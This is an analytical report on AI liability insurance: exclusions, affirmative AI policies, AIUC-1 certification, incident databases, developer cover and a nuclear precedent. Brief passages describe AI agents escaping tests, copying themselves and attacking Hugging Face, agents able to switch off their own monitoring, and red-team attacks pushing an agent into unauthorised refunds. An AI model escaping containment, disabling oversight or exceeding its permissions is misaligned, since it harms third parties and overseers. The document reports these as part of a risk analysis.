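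Companies may not notice the change until they make a claim. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large companies in Jia and colleagues' survey believed that their insurance already covered generative AI. Over two-thirds of all respondents said they would pay at least 10% more for such cover, which is easy to say in a survey that doesn't require payment. Jia and colleagues called this figure surprisingly high and advised caution.

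According to surveys by the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations using generative AI in at least one part of their business rose from 33% in 2023 to 65% in early 2024 and 71% in 2025. All of this growth came before the January exclusions, when most policies didn't mention AI. The figures show that businesses adopted AI quickly without buying special insurance, but not how they would respond to losing the cover they had.

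The best available evidence from after January is indirect. Anthropic's rapid growth in the third quarter shows that the exclusions had not stopped customers from spending heavily on AI. But heavy users could have spent more while cautious companies avoided AI, and many policies had not yet changed. Nobody appears to have published a better test, which would compare similar businesses whose insurers did and did not add an exclusion at renewal.

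If exclusions do discourage companies from using AI, the effect will probably be greatest where a mistake can hurt someone and the business can't buy other cover. Insurance Business reports that contractors couldn't buy a separate policy in the regulated market to replace the cover the exclusions removed. A building firm might therefore use AI for its invoices but not for its safety plans. The firm's AI supplier would lose some revenue, and would lose the same amount even if its models were the safest on the market, because the exclusion applies to all AI models.

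## Insurance written for AI and what underwriters ask for

While large insurers were seeking permission to exclude AI from ordinary policies, a few companies were selling "affirmative AI cover", policies that expressly include it. Their underwriters have a strong reason to study AI because these policies pay out when it fails. For evidence, they mostly test the client's own system, look at its past errors or follow lawsuits. One published standard also calls for safety test results from the company that trained the underlying model. This request is the closest known link between an insurance decision and the documents that the disclosure laws require.

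### The policies on sale

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a fraud-detection model. Its product, aiSure, pays when an AI system performs worse than promised, without requiring a lawsuit first. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, aiSure suits AI vendors that guarantee their product's accuracy to customers, and companies that rely on AI themselves, such as a carmaker that uses it to check for defects.

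Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, offers this cover with Munich Re up to a limit of €15 million, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. The policy states the performance target, which might require a property valuation model to come within 10% of the final sale price or a fraud detector to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

Munich Re's underwriters first examine how the client built the model and keeps it up to date, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. They then use past results to estimate how likely the model is to miss its target. For a fraud detector, the usual margin of error in such an estimate (the standard error) is:

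standard error = √[share caught × (1 − share caught) ÷ number of past frauds]

A detector that caught 98.5% of 10,000 past frauds has a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points, so its true rate is very unlikely to be below a 98% target. If it had caught 98.5% of only 400 frauds, the standard error would be about 0.6 points and its true rate could easily be below the target. An insurer would have to charge more in the second case, even though the observed catch rate is the same.

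This method works only for errors that happen often. Munich Re's *aiSure* describes the cover as suited to frequent errors that each cost little, unlike traditional policies against catastrophic loss.

Armilla and Testudo sell policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's market, mainly against legal claims. Armilla AI (2026) announced in January that it would cover a single organisation for up to $25 million, with a limit of $5 million per model. A company that depends on one model could therefore collect only $5 million if that model failed. The policy covers claims over defamatory output, an agent's wrong decisions, leaked data and damaged property. Insurance Journal's *Chaucer Launches Standalone TPL Cover for AI Underperformance* (2025) describes an earlier version, which covered false output and "model drift", a gradual loss of accuracy. In its Lloyd's profile, Armilla says it bases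 its underwriting on its own model evaluations and audits.

Testudo insures medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. It covers legal costs and damages when outsiders sue over what the AI produced, up to $9.25 million per client, according to FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*. The company told S&P Global that it could quote a price within an hour, using "high-level factors" about the client's business, how it uses AI and which company provides the model. That leaves no time for testing, and Testudo relies instead on a database of lawsuits, regulation and incidents, which Reinsurance News describes. Atrium, one of the insurers behind its policies, cites Testudo's finding that lawsuits over generative AI rose by 137% in a year. That helps show where claims are coming from, but many suits fail, and the number of companies using AI was also growing.

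Less is known about two larger specialist insurers, CFC and Beazley. CSIS reports that CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026, and that Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. CSIS does not list the questions. Chubb's guide for corporate buyers gives some idea of what an underwriter might want to see. Chubb advises buyers to document who is responsible for AI, check their suppliers and contracts more carefully, and rehearse how a claim would unfold before they renew.

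The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, covers losses caused by AI agents. Its founders came from Anthropic and METR, and it had raised $15 million by July 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported its launch. Co-founder Rune Kvist compared its work to car crash tests, which are run by independent bodies rather than manufacturers.

| Seller | What it covers | Main buyers | Highest reported limit | Evidence used |
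|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Performance below an agreed target; some legal claims | AI vendors, companies relying on AI | €15 million, through Mosaic | Past results; review of the model's development |
| Armilla | Legal claims over AI errors | AI vendors and business users | $25 million; $5 million per model | Its own evaluations and audits |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over AI output | Medium-sized and large business users | $9.25 million | Model provider, use and type of business; litigation data |
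| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | Companies that sell or use agents | $50 million | Certificate under its own standard |
| CFC | AI losses within seven existing products | Buyers of those products | Not stated | Not stated |
| Beazley | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Questions about AI governance |

Some policies don't cover companies that use another company's AI model, the most common kind of user. AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, added AI cover to its cyber policy in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. CSIS points out that this excludes companies using a service such as ChatGPT, probably because an underwriter can inspect a client's own model much more easily than a rented one.

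### One application, step by step

AIUC has published the standard it uses, AIUC-1, so outsiders can follow most of an application. The July 2026 version has 51 active requirements. AIUC attached them to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Suppose a retailer wants to insure an agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds.

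The retailer first has to define what it wants to certify. In AIUC's view, that is the whole system, including the model, its instructions, the software it can operate, the customer records it can see and the people who can stop it. Two retailers using the same model could run very different risks if one lets the agent refund up to $50 and the other up to $5,000.

An outside auditor then checks the retailer's safeguards against AIUC-1, which works much like a questionnaire backed by documents. The auditor checks whether the retailer has listed the ways the agent could cause harm and ranked them by severity, and whether a named person approved the test results before launch. The auditor also checks whether the agent can use only approved tools and whether the number and value of its transactions are limited. The retailer must also have plans for security breaches, harmful output and costly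 false statements, and keep logs that would let investigators reconstruct an incident. The standards body BSI is one of the firms that carry out these audits, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

AIUC runs the technical tests itself. For the refund agent, testers would try to make it pay an unauthorised refund, open restricted data or take decisions outside its job. Testers also check for harmful or false answers. The standard requires most of these tests at least every three months. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks before becoming the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The auditor LRQA names the software companies UiPath and Intercom as early adopters of the standard.

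AIUC issues a certificate if it is satisfied with the audit and the tests, and it insures only clients that have one. It reassesses each client every year. AIUC also advises banks to reassess an agent after a serious incident or any important change, such as a new model version or wider permissions. A retailer following that advice would need new tests if it raised the refund limit from $50 to $5,000.

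AIUC-1 does not specify how to turn the test results into a premium, which is difficult. If an agent passes 5,000 independent tests without a failure, there is 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06%. An agent that handles a million requests a year could still fail 600 times. If one failure in 50 led to a claim of $50,000, the insurer would pay $600,000 a year. If the true failure rate were a tenth as high, the insurer would pay $60,000, and the test results are consistent with both figures. Simulated attacks also differ from ordinary customers' requests, so they are better for finding weak safeguards than for estimating how often an agent will fail in normal use.

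Insurers could price cover using logs of each agent's actions, as Xu (2026) proposes in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. In a study of 1,000 such logs from software tasks, safeguards chosen to suit each log reduced the estimated average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. An insurer would still need claims from paying clients to know whether these estimates were realistic.

AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. It has reason to test strictly, since claims on bad agents would damage its insurance business, but also to keep the standard easy enough to attract customers. AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns that if many companies relied on the same few assessors, one flawed test could give all those companies false confidence.

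### Whether underwriters read developers' documents

AIUC-1 contains the only clear example. Two of its requirements concern misuse of the agent for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each calls for the model developer's own test results in that area, along with its safeguards. Large developers' transparency reports, which the law helps to keep available, summarise such assessments, so a retailer using Claude or ChatGPT could give the auditor one of these reports.

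This check probably puts little pressure on the leading developers. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026), a blog post by a compliance software vendor, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish such material, and calls collecting it "manual but straightforward". The two requirements set no pass mark, so a developer could satisfy them even with alarming results. They might matter more to a developer that published no tests, because its customers would have trouble getting certified. AIUC-1 does not require a developer's safety framework or incident reports. Its separate requirement to check model suppliers covers data handling, personal information, security and compliance, but does not mention catastrophic risk.

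Testudo asks which company provides the model, so in principle it could charge more to customers of a developer with a poor record. For that record, it describes drawing on lawsuits, regulation and incidents. Munich Re describes relying on the client's data and past results, and Armilla on its own evaluations. None of the three companies' public descriptions of underwriting mentions a safety framework, transparency report or mandated incident report, though any of them might also read system cards informally.

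This is mostly because the documents deal with catastrophes. An underwriter insuring the refund agent wants to know how often the agent will pay the wrong person, how much it can pay out before someone notices, and whether the retailer can recover the money. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that model cards and system cards "may inform due diligence" but do not show that a company has set up and controlled a particular system properly.

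Policy limits make the two kinds of information even harder to connect. The highest reported limit for affirmative AI cover is $50 million, a twentieth of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as a catastrophe in California. An insurer covering one responsible company would therefore pay the same for a $1 billion disaster as for a $100 billion one. It has some reason to care how likely a disaster is, but almost no reason to care how far the losses would exceed the limit, unless one faulty model could harm many of the insurer's clients at once.

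The two kinds of information do overlap in cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws quickly can increase losses for cyber insurers even if their clients never use AI. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models because developers had restricted access to some of them and many public tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models. Insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Better disclosure of a model's hacking ability could help these insurers, but they would probably respond by raising premiums for potential victims, and the developer would pay nothing extra.

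So far, insurers have also had few claims that would prompt them to ask for AI disclosures. The cyber insurer Resilience found that attacks specific to AI, such as manipulating a model with hidden instructions, caused none of its losses in the first half of 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026). More than 85% of its losses came from people who believed a fraudulent message, voice or request. Some of those frauds may have used AI, but an underwriter would learn more about that risk from a client's payment procedures than from a model developer's risk assessment.

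### A national incident database

CSIS proposes filling part of the gap with an AI incident database at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), modeled on a system NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses, NASA removes their names, and those who report get limited protection from punishment. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year. Under the CSIS proposal, companies could report routine AI failures voluntarily, and CSIS would ask Congress to require reports of severe failures in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

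*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also calls for better incident data, as one of eight things insurers need to offer limits in the billions by 2030. Its 37 authors include people from AIUC, the broker Aon and several insurers. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI also took part, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The report estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

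Public databases of AI incidents already help underwriters decide what to ask. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk, studied 357 incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026, using sources such as the AI Incident Database. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that no standard cybersecurity measure would have helped in 329 of them. Multi-factor authentication, for example, can confirm who is using a system but can't detect a legal citation that an AI has invented. An insurer that reused its cyber questionnaire would therefore miss most of these risks.

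These databases are much less useful for setting a price, because they record failures without recording how many systems ran safely. A hundred reported errors would suggest a serious risk among 1,000 agents but not among ten million. Journalists also report unusual incidents more readily than costly but dull ones. A national database would not show failure rates either, unless it also collected figures on how much companies use AI. AIUC suggests recording what failed, which safeguard limited the damage and which supplier's model was involved. This would at least let insurers compare similar cases.

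Companies may also hesitate to take part. The Federal Aviation Administration can reward pilots for reporting because it is also the agency that would punish them. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so it has no penalties to waive, and it could not stop an injured customer from seeking a report in court. CSIS accepts that shielding reports from lawsuits would require legislation, but says the voluntary database could start without it.

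The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the market needs so much help. They argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, because insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies and specialist cover would develop as it had for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that shared data would bring that market years sooner. Both could be right about insurance for ordinary business mistakes. But if the database omitted names, as CSIS proposes for voluntary reports, it would be no better than the states' pooled summaries at showing which developer's models fail most often.

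### Licensed verifiers

CSIS also wants governments to license independent organisations that would check AI systems against agreed standards. Insurers could then rely on these organisations' reports instead of inspecting every client themselves. The nonprofit Fathom developed this idea and funded the CSIS paper, so the paper is not an independent endorsement.

Connecticut passed the first such law in June 2026. It lets the state license up to five verifiers in a pilot starting in July 2027. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence if someone sues them. An Ohio bill, still in committee in early August, would go further by creating a presumption that a verified company was not liable for harms the verifier had checked for. To overcome it, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, misrepresentation or concealment.

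Insurers would probably charge verified companies less under the Ohio bill, but a lower premium would not prove that their AI was safer. If victims found it harder to win in court, insurers would pay less even with the same number of accidents. A company expecting this protection might also take less care with dangers the verifier had overlooked.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that companies would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage investments could look for a credit rating agency that would give them a good rating, and Weil expects AI companies to do the same. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules remove some conflicts of interest, but verifiers would still want repeat business from their clients. Insurers could correct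 for this by refusing reports from verifiers whose clients later had many claims, if there were enough claims to compare.

The Illinois act sets rules on the financial ties and fees of those who audit frontier developers, so CSIS is too harsh in criticising the audits for lacking standards for auditors' independence. But Illinois does not license the auditors or ask them to judge whether a developer's framework is good enough.

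The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill published in Congress in June 2026, would do both. It would make large frontier developers hire a licensed verifier within a year of the bill's passage and every six months after that. The verifier could read unredacted documents and would have to judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate. If underwriters could see the findings, they would for the first time have regular, comparable outside judgements of each major developer. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating AI model development, which could override some of the disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois.

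## Liability cover for OpenAI and Anthropic

The policies described so far mostly protect companies that use AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also buy their own insurance, and if their insurers charged more to cover dangerous models, the companies training those models would pay the extra cost directly. But both developers seem to insure only a small part of what they might owe in damages, so insurers have little influence over them. Some researchers therefore want a law that makes developers insure against catastrophes, as American nuclear operators must.

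### What the two developers have insured

The best-known figure for OpenAI comes from October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. According to Insurance Journal (2025), which relayed the report, one person put the amount significantly lower, and all the newspaper's sources thought the cover was far too small for the lawsuits OpenAI might lose. CSIS repeated the $300 million figure in 2026. The figure is now more than a year old, and OpenAI may have bought more cover since.

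OpenAI was also looking at "self insurance", which here meant setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, which summarises part of the same report. One source said OpenAI had discussed creating a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. OpenAI had raised about $60 billion by then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, so its reported cover was about 0.5% of that amount.

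Anthropic's only large liability payment on record is its $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. Semafor reported in October 2025 that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. A year later, the prospectus disclosed that insurance had not paid the full amount, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). CSIS goes further and describes Anthropic as paying the settlement from its balance sheet. None of these accounts gives the insurers' share. The settlement equaled almost 5% of all the money Anthropic had raised by October 2025, but only about 1% of the cash it held a year later.

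Anthropic's undated job advertisement for a *Head of Insurance & Business Risk* lists the kinds of insurance the company buys: directors' and officers', cyber, property and casualty, and technology errors and omissions, which is professional liability insurance for technology companies. The new manager would decide when to insure a risk and when to keep it, place it with a captive insurer or transfer it by contract. Anthropic also wants this person to "help shape how the insurance market approaches AI-specific risk". Insurers that lack data may welcome the help, but they would then be relying partly on Anthropic to learn how to assess its risks.

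The prospectus warned investors that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as Nolan reported. Insurers might also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Liberty's head of cyber insurance called the warning "a signal" in Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*. This comment to a journalist shows that at least one insurer noticed a disclosure required by securities law, but not that it changed its policies in response.

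Sellers also found that Anthropic had given some customers uncapped indemnities. Suppose a court orders a customer to pay $50 million because Claude reproduced someone's copyrighted text. If Anthropic has promised to cover such claims up to $10 million, the customer pays the other $40 million, but if the promise has no cap, Anthropic pays the full $50 million. Microsoft and OpenAI made promises about copyright claims in 2023, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025).

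CSIS, by contrast, argues that developers' contracts usually cap the developer's liability and leave customers to bear most losses. Both can be true, because a contract can cap liability for most failures and leave one kind of claim uncapped. Insurance policies have limits, so Anthropic would have to pay any part of an indemnity claim above its policy limit itself.

### Why insurers have little influence

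If OpenAI's cover is only $300 million, neither a higher premium nor a refusal to renew would hurt it much. To estimate the size of the American market, Trout assumes a year's premium averages 2% to 3% of the cover. At that rate OpenAI would pay $6 million to $9 million. Even if AI cover cost five times as much and the insurer doubled the price after reading an alarming risk report, OpenAI would pay an extra $30 million to $45 million, a tiny fraction of what it spends on computing power. If the insurer refused to renew, the company could set aside $300 million of its own money.

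The policy limit also gives the insurer little reason to investigate how far losses from an accident could exceed $300 million. A captive insurer would weaken outside scrutiny further, because the developer would be inspecting itself.

Insurers that sell the ordinary policies may have a little more influence. Trout notes that a developer can hardly do business with large companies without general liability and cyber insurance. A reckless developer could lose sales if every insurer refused to sell it these policies. But the policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so insurers have little reason to examine the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses when they sell them.

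A developer with little insurance must pay for its own mistakes, which gives it good reason to take care as long as it has enough money to pay. Economists call a company without enough money judgment-proof, because a court can award damages that the victims will never collect.

Trout asked in 2025 whether frontier developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise more money quickly, and Trout wasn't sure that investors would provide it. Anthropic has since become much richer. It had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, before its share sale, though Mowshowitz estimates that it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. It could now probably pay $20 billion, but neither it nor its insurers could pay for a catastrophe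 costing $1 trillion.

### When insurance reduces harm

Trout's December 2025 article sets out a general model of when insurance makes accidents less likely or less harmful, as well as paying for them. Trout works for AIUC, the start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, but other organisations funded the research.

The model starts with how careful a company would be without insurance. Ideally, it would keep spending on safety until another dollar prevented less than a dollar of harm. Companies often stop earlier, for instance because they could never pay for the worst accident. Moral hazard can make them more careless still once they are insured. The insurer can push in the other direction by inspecting the client, setting conditions or charging less for good safeguards. The overall result is:

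net effect on care = effect of the insurer's efforts − moral hazard

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident. A safeguard costing $40 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $100 million of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But because the developer can lose only its $5 billion, the safeguard would save it an average of just $25 million a year. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer doesn't buy it.

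Now suppose the law makes the developer insure the full $20 billion. If the insurer can check that the safeguard works, it can cut the premium by about $100 million, which gives the developer a good reason to install it. If the insurer can't check this, the premium stays the same. The developer's incentive then falls from $25 million without insurance to zero, so it would no longer buy even a $10 million version of the safeguard.

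A developer as rich as Anthropic would save the full $100 million in this example with or without insurance. Trout doubts that a shortage of assets is the main problem, and guesses that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

Other pressures seem more important to Trout. Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous. Safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals can copy the results. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and a manager who expects to leave in three years has little reason to prepare for an accident that may be 20 years away. An insurance premium makes the company pay for part of that risk this year.

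As evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites reports of hurried safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. All of this dates from before SB 53 took effect. It gives some reason to think developers take too little care, but it doesn't show that an insurer would know what they should do instead.

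Trout expects insurance to help most with rare disasters that hurt people who are not customers. If a model gives false answers, customers can already punish its developer by buying from someone else, but people who are not customers have no contract to cancel. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. Seven months after the article appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, but did not cause a catastrophe.

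Developers probably won't buy enough of this cover voluntarily, because the most overconfident ones will see the least need for it. Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal mandate. A few major developers would have to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and none could use a captive insurer that it alone owned. Ideally, they would all use one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its clients. Developers could not switch to a less strict insurer, and the insurer could fund safety research without rival insurers benefiting for free.

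Trout thinks a broad mandate covering everyday losses would work less well, and sees little need for government to intervene in the market for insurance against ordinary AI failures. AIUC sells insurance in that market, so the proposal would not force anyone to buy AIUC's existing product.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power is the closest precedent for such a mandate. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of large reactors to have liability insurance. A group of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers provides it, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums according to an engineering score. Private companies agreed to take part only after the government promised them financial backing.

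In 1975 Congress added a second layer of cover for nuclear accidents. If an accident costs more than the first policy will pay, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute. Suppose there are 90 reactors and each reactor's operator owes up to $150 million. The second layer would then add up to $13.5 billion to a first layer of, say, $500 million. Five AI developers would each have to contribute $2.7 billion to raise the same amount as the second layer.

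This gave the operators a financial reason to care about one another's safety, but they did not police themselves effectively. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which ANI insured, partly melted down. The public backlash hurt operators that had done nothing wrong. The industry's operators then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Operators must join INPO before they can buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's findings affect their premiums.

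| Nuclear arrangement | What it pays for | When operators pay | Nearest AI equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANI policy | Claims by victims | Every year | Developers' voluntary liability insurance |
| Second layer from 1975 | Claims above the first policy | After a large accident | None |
| NEIL policy, with INPO inspections | Mainly operators' own losses | Every year | None; the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shares safety practices |

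Trout concludes from this history that companies take a shared risk more seriously when they pay for it in advance. Trout also concludes that a mutual can do more than an ordinary insurer to make its members act responsibly, because they own it and all suffer when one of them fails.

The history gives weaker support to compulsory liability insurance than to industry self-regulation. INPO relied mostly on peer pressure, and its members had a strong reason to listen so soon after Three Mile Island. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can take away an operator's licence. INPO once brought about the removal of two senior executives by passing the Commission damaging information about their company. NEIL mainly insures damage to its members' own plants, where they already have strong reasons to be careful. Trout accepts that moral hazard is usually worse when the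 losses fall on others, as they would in an AI catastrophe.

Nuclear operators also need a licence to run a reactor and seldom change its basic design, whereas frontier developers can train a model in the United States without a licence and may replace it within months. An AI version of INPO would therefore have to inspect more often, with less power to act on what it found.

CSIS also takes Price-Anderson as a model, but its purpose is to let businesses keep buying cover and using AI. It wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. If the backstop were free, developers could become less careful, because taxpayers would bear the worst losses. In earlier work, Trout suggested that the government could charge developers risk-based premiums and spend the money on safety.

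### Objections to a mandate

Nobody can reliably price insurance against an AI catastrophe. If the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss is 1 in 10,000, the average loss is $2 million a year, but at 1 in 100 it is $200 million. No insurer has enough data to choose between these figures, and a premium that is a hundred times too low would do almost nothing to make a developer careful.

Trout replies that insurers don't always need a long record of past losses. They use physical models for hurricanes, epidemiological models for disease and network analysis for cyberattacks. When a single claim could ruin an insurer, it has to investigate the risk before accidents happen. Trout admits that insurers are much better at pricing dangers they have identified than ones nobody has thought of, but doubts that any other institution does better.

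This argument justifies an insurer's inspections better than its prices. An insurer could require outside testing or secure test environments without knowing the exact chance of disaster. But it would still need to know which measures work, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's own methods would detect a rise in risk.

Requiring developers to buy insurance would also achieve little if they were rarely liable for the harm they caused. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to a group advising California on AI. A company that never expects to pay damages has no reason to insure against them, and if it is forced to, the insurer will expect few claims and charge little. If courts decided, for example, that developers owed nothing to the companies their agents broke into, an insurer would have no reason to charge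 a developer more for poor containment.

Trout largely agrees. The model takes liability law as given, but Trout argues that clear and strict rules make insurance work better. When the rules are vague, an insurer can save money by helping its client avoid blame, as Schwarcz and Wolff found with lawyers in cyber insurance. Preventing the accident is more likely to be the cheaper choice if the client must pay whether or not it was careless.

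Weil and Arnold reason similarly about disclosure. They think it can help courts to settle claims and companies to divide liability in their contracts, but they don't expect information alone to make developers pay for the risks they create. They compare AI with climate change, where decades of reasonably clear science did far too little to change the incentives of fossil fuel companies. They think liability could make AI developers pay for those risks, much as a carbon price makes emitters pay for their emissions.

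Trout also considers another worry, that lawmakers would treat compulsory insurance as a substitute for direct regulation. The nuclear industry shows that a country can have both, and that private inspectors may even depend on a regulator their members fear. Insurers sometimes lobby for stricter rules themselves, as American car insurers did for compulsory airbags.

The political bargain could still be a bad one. In return for accepting a mandate, AI developers might ask for a limit on their liability like the one the Price-Anderson Act gives the nuclear industry. Trout would accept limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophes, provided that liability was also strict. Weil and Arnold warn against broad protection from lawsuits for companies that meet only light requirements, such as publishing information or hiring outside evaluators. A developer with that protection would have less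 reason to take precautions the law didn't list.

### SB 53 and directors' and officers' insurance

Directors' and officers' insurance links disclosure to the cost of cover more directly, and it needs no new mandate. If statements in a safety framework about what a company does turn out to be false, investors may sue the people who run the company, and their insurer may have to pay.

Soon after California passed SB 53, Abrams, head of claims at the specialist insurer Baleen Specialty, warned other insurers that AI companies' safety frameworks could lead to shareholder claims against directors. The warning appeared in an October 2025 article for The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability. Suppose a framework promises constant monitoring of the company's AI agents, while the directors know that the agents can switch the monitoring off. If an accident exposes this and the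 share price falls, shareholders could accuse the directors of misleading them or failing to supervise the company. Abrams compares this with the litigation against SolarWinds, a software company sued over its statements about cybersecurity after hackers compromised its products.

The sums could be large, since a 10% fall from Anthropic's offering price would cost buyers of its newly sold shares about $8 billion. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers or misleading statements, and Abrams expects their complaints to leave a written record that shareholders' lawyers could use. Directors of companies that merely use AI might also face questions if they chose a supplier without reading its disclosures.

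Abrams probably overstates the reach of SB 53 in one example, which treats a chatbot's alleged role in a teenager's suicide as a likely reportable incident. Most harmful conversations fall outside the statute's narrow definition of an incident, so an underwriter shouldn't expect developers to report them to the state.

Abrams suggests only that insurers may want to look more closely, and does not report that any insurer had changed a premium, limit or exclusion because of SB 53. The closest evidence of a price change is in Anthropic's prospectus. According to Sellers, it disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, but nothing ties the increase to SB 53. Anthropic was about to acquire many public shareholders who could sue it, and it had received an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission. Either would give an insurer good reason to charge more. Companies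 negotiate these policies in private, so an insurer could have reacted to SB 53 without outsiders knowing.

If insurers start reading safety frameworks for this purpose, they will look for statements that could lose the developer a lawsuit. Research that Trout cites found that directors' and officers' insurers often do little to prevent misconduct, and that insurers covering workplace claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued. An insurer worried about a promise of constant monitoring could ask the developer to improve its monitoring, but asking for a vaguer promise would be cheaper, and SB 53 leaves developers plenty of room to write one.

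## How companies choose and contract with AI suppliers

A company that wants to use a frontier model can refuse to sign a contract until the developer accepts the customer's terms. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argued in *AI Governance through Markets* that customers could use this power to make AI safer, because developers that reduced their risks would win more contracts. However, the available evidence suggests that companies mostly press AI suppliers about data, reliability and price. When large customers got Anthropic to change how it sold its most capable models in 2026, they were objecting to a safety measure.

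### How a bank might buy a frontier model

If a large American bank wanted a model to summarise customers' complaints and draft replies, its security and privacy staff would usually start by sending the supplier a questionnaire. For a supplier that promises to keep no data, Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, suggests asking whether it still keeps logs or safety signals and whether any person can read the buyer's material. Willing also suggests asking where the supplier stores monitoring data, who controls the encryption keys, and which countries' authorities could get access.

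In joint guidance issued in 2023, federal bank regulators told banks to look at a supplier's finances, information security, subcontractors and insurance, and at how it handles and reports incidents. The guidance predates the AI disclosure laws and applies equally to payroll companies and AI developers.

The supplier can answer many of these questions with certificates. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as privacy and availability. To be certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a company must show an auditor that it has policies for its AI systems, makes someone responsible for them and assesses their risks. Neither certificate limits what a model can do, so a developer could hold both and still sell a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon.

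Lawyers then negotiate who may see the bank's data, how quickly the supplier must report a breach and who pays if something goes wrong. Customers can win expensive promises at this stage. According to Tomei and colleagues, some AI suppliers offer uncapped indemnities to keep their sales up. A hospital would also need a business associate agreement, which American health privacy law requires before a supplier can handle patients' records. Under it, the supplier must tell the hospital about breaches of those records.

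Breach notices required by contract go directly to the customer, unlike California's confidential incident reports, but they cover only the customer's own data. If a developer's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, an ordinary breach clause would probably not require the developer to tell its customers.

| Document | Asks for a safety framework? | Asks for dangerous-capability tests? | Notifies the customer of incidents? |
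|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | No | No | No |
| ISO 42001 certificate | No | No | Requires a plan for telling users |
| US bank regulators' guidance | No | No | Tells banks to seek this in contracts |
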